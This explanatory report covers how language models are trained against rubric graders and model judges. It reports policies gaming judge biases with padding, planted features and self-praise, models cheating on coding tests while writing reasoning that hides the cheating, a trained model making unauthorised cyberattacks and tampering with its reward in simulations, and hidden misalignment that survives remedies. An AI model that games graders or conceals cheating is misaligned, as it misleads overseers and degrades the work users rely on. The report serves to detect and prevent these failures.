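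When a model judges its own answers, the same error can affect both the answer and the judgment. If it wrongly predicts that an angry hospital mainly wants a discount, it will recommend one and then prefer that advice. Both projects therefore also use evidence other than the model's own judgments. Moonshot AI keeps updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, while Lu and colleagues mix such tasks and known preferences into the same training. This should make the model a better judge of mathematics, but may not give it enough information about hospitals to correct its own advice.

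### Biases in comparison

Judges may prefer one memo over another because of the order in which they appear. When Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders, it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an unbiased judge. They kept only examples where Claude chose correctly in both orders, but their own judge then began to favour the second text until further training corrected this.

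*Open Rubric System* also compares each pair in both orders and records "Same" if the verdicts conflict. In training, the share of "Same" verdicts rose from about 30% to 45%, which left almost half the comparisons without a preference. Forcing the judge to choose, however, would have added noise. The same judge's share was 6% to 20% on public benchmarks, where answers resemble each other less than one policy's attempts do.

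Swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for length, because the judge can favor the longer memo in either position. It may take extra paragraphs as a sign of care even when the sales director wouldn't read them. *MiMo-V2.6* deducts points from successful attempts that are long compared with other successes at the same task. It applies this penalty only when enough attempts succeed, so the model can still explore hard tasks at greater length.

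Comparisons can also reward unjustified confidence. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 warns that its criteria may favour assertive answers even when a question is ambiguous, because they discourage hedging and reward a clear recommendation. Jia and colleagues report that their trained model took clearer stances and hedged less, which they count as an improvement. That may be true in casual conversation, but if the account manager has an 80% chance of keeping the hospital, a memo that promises a renewal is worse than one that gives the odds, even if it reads better.

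A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own or comes from a related model. In *RankBuffer*, for example, the policy and the judge both belong to the Qwen family. All attempts in a group come from the same policy, so the style they share gives none of them an advantage. But if one memo wins because it sounds slightly more like the judge, the trainer reinforces its phrasing, and after enough updates the policy may write to suit the judge instead of the sales director.

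## What does a model learn when the grader is wrong?

A policy that writes to suit its judge resembles an employee whose bonus depends on an incomplete measure of her work. Steven Kerr collected cases of this in his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote faculty for their publications. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the pattern with a model of a worker who divides her effort among several tasks. If she finds an hour of effort equally burdensome on every task, she works only on whatever pays most per hour. A larger bonus for the measured task can therefore leave the employer worse off than a flat salary would. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead them to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

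A trainer has to score a policy's responses differently, because the policy learns nothing from equal scores. Suppose the rubric for the renewal memo has ten criteria worth a point each. Nine ask for something the memo should contain, such as a cause, a revenue estimate or a warning about other customers' contracts, and one asks that it contain nothing irrelevant. A focused memo that covers five of the nine and includes nothing irrelevant scores 6 out of 10. A memo that covers all nine under separate headings, each with its own caveats, loses the point for relevance and scores 9. If a group contains two of each, the mean score is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantages are −0.15 for the focused memos and +0.15 for the padded ones. Once a memo has lost the point for relevance, further caveats don't lower its score, so the memos grow until they touch on everything the rubric might ask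 for. The sales director then has to search several pages for the recommendation. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive her, because the trainer reinforces whatever scored well.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested how much of a rising score reflects better work by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model four times, twice on medical questions and twice on scientific ones. The two runs in each field differed only in the judge that applied the rubrics, which was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks had no effect on training.

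On the starting model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

The researchers then measured what each policy was learning to get credit for. Every 25 updates, they looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the exploitation rate:

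E = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If a renewal memo newly earns credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects the first, E is 5/10. The results were:

| | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
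| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end, most of the work that the weak judge newly credited was work the panel would not have credited. The medical rate starts high partly because the starting model met few criteria, earning about a quarter of the available medical marks according to the panel. The weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria, but these made up roughly a third of the credits it gave. A judge that looks 83% accurate can therefore be a much worse source of rewards than that figure suggests.

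The measure probably overstates what the policy has learned, since a judge that grades a criterion inconsistently from one check to the next will also produce "new" credits. But random inconsistency doesn't readily explain why the rate rose under the weak judge and stayed level under the strong one.

Training with the weak judge raised the panel's marks for the medical answers from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 updates, but they slipped to 0.36 by update 450. HealthBench scores similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues could detect the turning point with a statistic computed from the policy's word probabilities, but not from the weak judge's own scores. When they repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger models got better marks from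 the panel, but their exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### How the judges went wrong

The researchers had a model explain each of the wrong credits in the four runs and sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples here apply them to the renewal memo:

| What the judge does | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the expected revenue of two offers, and the memo gives it for only one |
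| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the failures in March, and the memo mentions "recent difficulties" |
| Accepts something related to the requirement | 29.4% | The criterion asks what the lowest-price clauses would cost, and the memo advises "considering other customers" |

All these errors favour a memo that mentions many subjects without taking a position on any. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong judge, but the proportions of each type hardly changed between judges, between fields or during training. Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent these errors, because the grading instructions already told both judges to mark a multi-part criterion as unmet unless the answer met every part, except when the parts were introduced as examples.

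The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, using a measure on which perfect agreement scores 100. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge just over 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Because the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The rates of 15% to 28% in those runs are therefore less certain evidence of gaming than the rise under the weak judge. They also ran each setting only once, so it is unclear how much the curves would vary between runs.

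### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better judge wouldn't prevent the padded renewal memo, because that memo really does contain all nine things the rubric asks for. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem in the medical model they had trained with the strong judge. The frontier models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they compared them using the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings without it, out of 7, were:

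| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. To see why, the researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to be free of errors or other faults carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither description. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

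This imbalance is easy to create, because an expert can list the facts that a good answer should include but can't list every way of being misleading or tedious. The effect is clearest with disclaimers. The model learned to add warnings that the rubrics required, such as advice to see a doctor, and the share of those criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but its safety rating fell slightly. Similarly, a renewal memo can end up with a warning in every paragraph without its advice being any more prudent.

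The fall in factual correctness may also come largely from longer answers. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the content criteria tended to make more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. These correlations don't prove that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline, and nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric to test this.

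The 78.4% figure also depends on the judges' instructions. The judges had no rubric, but they were told to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall mark, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A busy doctor might well agree, but the instructions favour the original model's short answers, and no doctor compared the two models' answers. The same trained model's overall rating fell much less on HealthBench's questions, from 4.64 to 4.41.

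One remedy is to give faults more weight. In the invented rubric for the renewal memo, making relevance worth 5 points instead of 1 would put the focused memo ahead, 10 points to 9. This works only if the judge can tell a needless caveat from a necessary one. Omitting the warning that forty other customers could claim the same discount, for example, could cost the company $800,000 a year. Judges may not be good enough at this, which is how Li and colleagues explained the lower score they got with penalties. A word limit is cruder, but it doesn't rely on the judge, and it would force the policy to choose which of the nine points to make.

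### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, so researchers can rarely tell which of them a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by planting one known bias at a time. In their test bed, called CHERRL, one model judge marks an answer against its rubric and another checks only whether the answer contains a particular feature. The reward is

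R = rubric score + 0.5b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Because the system records the two parts separately, the researchers can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering HealthBench's medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score levelled off or fell:

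| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Update at which gaming began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

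The odds ratio measures the association between the feature and quality in the first 60 updates, before any gaming. It is the odds that a good answer had the feature, divided by the odds that any other answer had it. If 10% of good renewal memos and 18% of the others contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.10/0.90)/(0.18/0.82), or about 0.5.

Within each kind of task, gaming began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rubric score reinforces any feature that tends to accompany good answers, so the policy soon uses that feature more and receives the bonus more often. When a feature is more common in poor answers, the rubric score initially discourages it. Six runs are not many to base a general rule on, but the explanation fits the renewal memo. Competent memos often have headings, so a policy would probably learn to exploit a judge's bias toward headings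 long before a bias toward self-praise. A reviewer would also be slower to object to the headings.

Once a policy had found a feature, how fast the feature spread depended on how hard it was to produce. In most runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 updates. The fixed layout spread more slowly, and the model could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus didn't speed this up. The researchers think the features in the two runs without gaming were too rare for the policy to find in the time it had, and the trainer can't reinforce a feature that no attempt contains.

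Gaming the grader reduced the quality of the work itself. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with a bonus for particular words, and 36.1, below its starting score, after training with a bonus for self-praise. This damage may not show up on a general test. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers to everyday requests, the instruction-following model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge favored the same habits.

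The experiment used only one small policy, and its fixed bonus for one feature is simpler than a real judge's preferences. The rubric score used as the clean measure also comes from a model with its own biases. The results are therefore better evidence about how a policy finds a bias than about how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Does gaming spread to other behaviour?

A padded memo wastes the director's time, but a model that learned to game one grader and then misbehaved in unrelated work would be a more serious problem. Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through training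 on invented documents. It then trained the model on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also did worse on tests of behaviour unrelated to those tasks.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant games simple tasks, many unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), the models also gamed unfamiliar tasks, and some but not all of them misbehaved in other ways.

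Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have produced less clear results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models on programming tasks with three known loopholes. When the instructions described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings. The cheating did not consistently spread to other behaviour. Among the models that learned to cheat after training on invented documents, the overall rate of misbehaviour ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and much of it came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague. In two of the four models, the documents alone had raised the rate before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't account for all of the misbehaviour.

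In the same experiments, models trained with a penalty for moving away from their starting point still learned to cheat, but more often than models trained without the penalty, they wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. Anyone who relied on that reasoning to catch the cheating would have missed it.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less spread. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on varied coding tasks with many loopholes, without telling the models about any of the loopholes. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no misbehaviour in tests without an obvious score to raise. The researchers also told one of the models during training that cheating was evil, hoping that disobedience would make its behaviour worse, but this changed almost nothing. Their best guess is that the models learned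 a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition. They caution that nearly all their tasks involved software and that longer or better training might have had a different result.

Anthropic's later experiment produced much more serious behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations with a grader to satisfy, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. Where there was no clear grader, the trained model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. One simulation was based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging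 Face. METR investigated the real incident and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation scored them.

These results differ on how far misbehaviour goes, but in the two most recent experiments, the trained models behaved worst when they could see or guess what would be scored. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, which it defines as a model representing its grader and basing its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. It reports that versions of several frontier models saved during training reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. The difference in severity may come from the models, how hard the researchers trained them, or the number and realism of the environments, but the experiments changed too many of these at once to say which.

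It is also unclear how much of this applies to office work. Most of these experiments rewarded blatant cheating on code, where a model has to evade a test it could recognise as legitimate. A model that adds headings to a renewal memo breaks no rule, and may learn only to add headings. The risk is probably greater when the model acts as well as writes. For instance, if the grader counts renewals recorded in the customer database, a model could learn to record renewals that never happened, which is much closer to the cheating in the coding experiments.

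### Remedies that hide the problem

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that gaming the grader is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to associate gaming with disobedience. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the spread of misbehaviour by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's 2025 study, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

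Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehaviour that such remedies leave behind. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless conversations and code with undisclosed security flaws. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a model trained on only 20% flawed code gave such answers 22.3% of the time when it was told to answer in a Python template, which resembled the code it had trained on. Models that trained on 10,000 harmless conversations after the flawed code showed the same pattern.

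Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness. The instruction used in training could bring the bad behaviour back, and so could similar instructions or even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when a model trained on text it had written itself, or on text that included reasoning. Adding reasoning and changing the source of the training text cut one model's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model on its own text, with reasoning included, which may be why inoculation prompting worked better for Anthropic. All of these experiments trained models by imitation, so it isn't known how much hidden misbehaviour would remain after reinforcement learning.

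A model trained on renewal memos with a faulty judge is most likely to show what it learned when a company gives it similar work, with a mailbox, a customer database and a memo due by noon. Good behaviour in general conversation is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong in training.

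## How is a grader tested before and during training?

A model may learn faults from a bad grader that don't show up in ordinary conversation, so builders test the grader as well as the model. They usually start by having experts and the grader mark the same work, then comparing their verdicts.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders match, and it can make a useless judge look good. Suppose 10 of 100 renewal memos reveal another customer's terms, and the judge reports no leak in any of them. The judge misses every leak but still agrees with the account manager on 90 memos.

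Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Here p is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected if each of the two graders kept the same proportions of yes and no but assigned them at random. In the example, c is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two graders.

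Another common measure, macro-F1, scores each verdict separately and averages the results. For one verdict,

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors),

where "correct" counts the cases in which the judge rightly gave that verdict, and "errors" counts the cases in which it gave the verdict wrongly or failed to give it. The careless judge gets 180/190 = 0.95 for "no leak" and 0 for "leak", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

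These figures don't show whether the judge's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. A false positive means the judge credited a memo with something it doesn't do, and a false negative means the judge withheld credit the memo had earned. Both distort training, but false positives are more dangerous because the policy can learn to cause more of them. False negatives steer the policy away from sound approaches, as when a judge rejects every telephone call.

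### Experts and judges on professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For each of the 220 public tasks, experts from the same occupation saw the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Graders could still sometimes identify Grok's work because the model referred to itself by name.

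Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between verdicts H₁ and H₂ is the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on this measure, and an automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. The gap of five points is larger than it looks, because two graders who tossed coins would score 50%. The experts scored 20.8 points above that level, and the automatic grader scored 15.7 points above it.

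*GDPval* compares whole pieces of work, while *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria. 182 finance and legal professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Two experts and several judges marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks, criterion by criterion. Separately, an independent expert reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as valid. That figure doesn't measure whether experts agree about answers or whether any criteria are missing.

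*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The person who wrote each task also marked three models' answers to it, and two other people with the same expertise re-marked 1,127 of the verdicts. Reviewers had asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria at some stage.

| | Expert against expert | Judge against expert |
|---|---|---|
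| GDPval | 70.8% agreement | 65.7% agreement |
| PRBench | κ = 0.589, macro-F1 = 0.813 | κ = 0.603, macro-F1 = 0.801 (o4-mini) |
| ProfBench | κ = 0.912 | macro-F1 = 0.787 (GPT-OSS-120B) |

The judges' macro-F1 is about 0.8 on both PRBench and ProfBench. On PRBench, that is close to what one expert scores against another. ProfBench's experts agreed far more closely, with a kappa of 0.912. If about half the criteria are met, that corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.96, so the judge is still well below expert agreement. ProfBench's experts may have agreed more partly because many of its criteria cover only whether an answer states a particular fact.

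HealthBench, which is much larger with 48,562 criteria, also uses macro-F1 to compare judges with physicians. Akyürek and colleagues report higher macro-F1 scores than HealthBench, both between experts and between judge and expert.

A judge can agree well with experts overall and still favour some models' answers over others. *ProfBench* measures this bias by subtracting, for each model's answers, the share of criteria that experts credited from the share that the judge credited. The bias index is the highest of these differences minus the lowest. On its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 had a macro-F1 of 77.0 out of 100, close to the best judge's 79.2. But it scored DeepSeek's and xAI's models 5.6 and 5.0 points lower than experts did, and OpenAI's o3 only 0.5 points lower, which gives an index of 5.1. A company that used this judge to choose between models would give OpenAI an unfair advantage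 over the other two suppliers. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an index of 1.0.

### Which way do judges err?

Before their training experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues tested five candidate judges on a small model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific questions. They took the majority verdict of their panel of three frontier models as the standard. The errors are percentages of all criteria:

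| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
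| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

More than a third of the last judge's medical verdicts credit something that the panel rejected. But it wrongly rejects only 1% of the medical criteria, the lowest share among the five judges, so a builder who tested it only on excellent answers would think it the best.

The panel gave the small model about a quarter of the available medical marks. If it also credited a quarter of the criteria, a judge that rejected every criterion would agree with it 75% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B does. On the same assumption, kappa would be about 0.79 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-4o-mini's kappa is close to the 0.589 between PRBench's experts, yet by the end of training most of the new credit it gave was unearned. The comparison is rough because the two kappas come from different answers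 and standards, but a judge that seems about as consistent as an expert isn't necessarily safe to train against.

Part of the reason is that training changes the work the judge marks. Suppose a judge always passes a memo with a section headed "Risks considered", even if the section contains nothing of use. Among ordinary memos, 3 in 100 have such an empty section and should fail. If the judge makes no other mistakes, it agrees with the account manager 97% of the time. But those three memos score well, so training leads the model to write more like them. Once 60 memos in 100 have the empty section, agreement falls to 40%, although the judge hasn't changed.

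Marking more ordinary memos before training would hardly help, because the mistake is rare among them. The account manager has to mark memos from the current policy at intervals during training, especially those with the highest scores. Even without training against the judge, its agreement with experts can vary with whose work it marks. GDPval's automatic grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own answers.

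### Submitting memos of known quality

The builder can find many faults before training by submitting work whose quality she already knows:

| Submission to the renewal task | Score from a sound grader |
|---|---|
| A memo by a second account manager who hasn't seen the reference | High |
| Sound memos recommending a discount, a repair by a fixed date and a telephone call | All high, and close together |
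| An empty file | The lowest of all |
| A memo that claims a thorough review but cites nothing from the files | Low |
| A good memo with the current price changed from $200,000 to $220,000 | Lower than the original |
| A good memo with a sentence added that gives another customer's price | Much lower than the original |
| A good memo with the revenue figures for two offers swapped, so that the recommendation no longer follows | Lower than the original |
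| A good memo with two pages of caveats added | No higher than the original |

The second manager's memo is a blind solve, and it tests the task as well as the grader. If she has to ask whether the hospital has already rejected an offer, and the workspace doesn't contain the answer, the task is missing information she needs. GDPval's reviewers checked that another member of the occupation could complete each task from the material supplied. Each task had five human reviews on average, but the experts who later graded the public tasks still rated 8.3% of them as underspecified.

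The builder uses the three sound memos to check for false negatives. A different person should write each one, because one person's memos may share habits that the grader rewards. If the call scores far below the discount, the builder can read the judge's verdict on each criterion to find out why.

The confident memo tests whether a judge treats a claim as evidence. According to Mehta and Chen, the judge's instructions in one of Surge AI's training sets give a response no credit for saying that it meets a criterion. In another set, which asks for values from charts, a response that offers two alternative values scores zero, so a model can't get credit by hedging. Xiaomi tests its office tasks with solutions that look right but leave the work undone.

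Small harmful edits are useful because everything else in the memo stays the same. If the score doesn't fall after the price changes to $220,000, the grader isn't checking the price. Judges' scores vary between readings, though, so the builder should score both versions several times. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar check, in which one judge marks the same open-ended criterion repeatedly and other judges mark it too. Conflicting verdicts suggest the criterion's wording is ambiguous. For repairs to code, Xiaomi requires the tests to give the same result in eight reruns.

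Invented submissions contain only the mistakes that the builder thought of, so Xiaomi also audits real attempts. A coding agent tries each task four times. An auditing agent then reads the instruction, the tests, the reference repair and everything the coding agent did. It writes down what a correct solution requires before judging the attempts. The tests may be too weak if the auditor rejects an attempt that passed, or too strict if it accepts one that failed. The auditor can also be wrong, so a disagreement only flags the task for further review. An account manager could audit four attempts at the renewal memo in the same way, provided she reads them before seeing their scores.

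### How often should the model succeed?

A grader can pass all these tests and still give no useful signal if the task is too hard or too easy. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee said a task might be dropped once the model passes it around 70% of the time.

At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) and 92% in 128. In a training group of 16 it is only 28%, so most groups would contain only failures. At the upper limit of 70%, nearly every group of 16 still contains both successes and failures, so the policy could keep learning, but the compute may be more useful on a harder task.

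A success rate of zero may mean that a task is very hard or that it is impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a blind solve settles which it is. If another person completes the task without help, it is feasible and may be worth keeping for later in training. Another interviewee suggested including tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model may become able to solve the hardest ones as it improves.

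When a task is hard, the few attempts that pass are worth reading closely, because many of them may be grading errors. Suppose the policy writes a sound memo 1% of the time, and the grader passes every sound memo but also 2% of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 sound memos and 198 unsound ones pass. The measured success rate is 3%, which meets the interviewees' target, but two-thirds of the reinforced memos are unsound. On an easier task where half the attempts were sound, only about 2% of the memos passed by the same grader would be unsound.

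The builder also has to decide what counts as success for the renewal memo. If she sets the threshold at 80% of the rubric's marks, she should check whether memos just above it are really better than memos just below it.

### Searching for exploits

Before training MiMo, Xiaomi used an agent whose only job was to find ways of earning a reward without doing the work. The agent started with cheating methods that the company had seen in early experiments, such as finding a published solution, and also looked for new ones. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent found many that hadn't appeared in training and that the existing safeguards didn't cover. Engineers then removed or restricted access to the leaked material and ran the agent again. Several rounds revealed further weaknesses, and Xiaomi stopped when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

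That result depends on how well the agent searches. The policy makes far more attempts than the agent did and changes as it learns, so Xiaomi kept auditing the policy's attempts during training. Its comparative grader for code confirmed cheating in less than 2% of attempts throughout training, for both model sizes.

Each update used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be around 500. These attempts did limited damage because they earned no reward. The 2% doesn't include cheating that the grader missed, and the confirmed share would fall if the model found a subtler way to cheat. Having people occasionally check attempts that the grader had cleared would help estimate how much it misses.

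In the renewal workspace, a similar agent might look for traces of what the hospital later did or for a copy of the rubric. It might also test whether a simulated sales director approves anything described as urgent. These flaws are easier to check for than a judge's bias toward headings, which isn't recorded in any file. To find that kind of weakness, the agent would have to write many bad memos and see which ones score well.

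### Judges that play no part in the reward

A judge that isn't used to compute the reward can show whether rising scores depend on the training judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues ran this check every 25 updates with a panel of three models. Using models from different companies makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The method is expensive. Each check covered 300 questions, and the medical rubrics averaged about 26 criteria, so three judges had to give roughly 23,000 verdicts. A builder can save money by checking less often or using fewer questions. Picking the version of the policy that the second judge scores highest also selects for that judge's mistakes, though much more weakly than training would. The builder can avoid this by having the account manager mark a set of memos once, at the very end.

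Surge AI trained one version of Nemotron with a GPT judge, but in some tests it graded the model with a Claude judge (on several benchmarks) or with programs (on another). Changing judges guards against the model learning one judge's preferences, but not against faults in the rubrics, which every judge has to apply.

### A stopping signal without a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the current policy a question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable each answer would be for the same policy with and without the rubric. The gap is

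Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question and rubric)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token, taken over all ten answers to each of 300 questions.

Suppose a memo written with the rubric in view has an average log-probability of −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it, a gap of −0.30. If the two values later become −0.50 and −0.60, the gap has narrowed to −0.10, and the policy is now more likely to write the same memo without seeing the rubric. On average, the gap can't rise above zero.

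In each of the four training runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's marks (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). Two quantities that both rise for most of a run can easily correlate highly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the panel's highest mark. With the weak judge, the gap and the panel's marks both peaked partway through training, while the judge's own scores kept rising until the end or very near it. A trainer who watched the gap could have stopped at about the right time without the panel's marks.

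The signal measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, yet frontier models without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. The experiments measured the signal on only one small policy, so the right time to stop may be less clear with other models.

### When an audit changes the result

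A broken criterion can obscure real progress or show progress that didn't happen. GDP.pdf is Surge AI's benchmark of 100 questions about PDF documents, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. Mehta and Chen trained Nemotron on similar questions, then had GPT and Claude agents audit the rubrics by reading both models' answers. The agents judged 49 criteria to be broken. The researchers removed those and re-graded another 27 with clearer instructions.

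| | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rubrics | 10.4% | 24.2% | 13.8 |
| Corrected rubrics | 12.4% | 31.0% | 18.6 |

Some increase was to be expected, because removing a criterion can't lower a score that requires an answer to meet all of them. The better model's larger gain is more informative. An impossible criterion fails answers that are otherwise perfect, and the better model has more of these, so the criterion lowers its score more.

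The audit is still weaker evidence than a correction made before anyone saw the results. Surge AI sells the training tasks, built the benchmark and ran the audit. One of the auditing models had also been the judge in both training and testing, so the audit could have missed a bias in its grading that the policy had learned to satisfy. The 95% intervals for the two gains, 7.8 to 20.2 points and 12.2 to 25.0, overlap heavily, although both scores come from the same questions. Mehta and Chen report both results, so readers can see how much the correction changed the gain.

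### What testing costs

Expert time is the main expense. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert over an hour. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded every attempt. Testing one model therefore took 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of one person's working time, which is too much for a trainer to repeat every week. In ProfBench, writing a task and its criteria and judging three answers took 10 to 20 hours.

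Small samples are cheaper but imprecise. If a judge agrees with the account manager on 80 of 100 independent verdicts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, which is too large to confidently distinguish an 80% judge from an 85% one. Four hundred verdicts would halve the standard error. Twenty verdicts on each of five memos give a less precise estimate than a hundred on separate memos, because mistakes about the same memo tend to be correlated.
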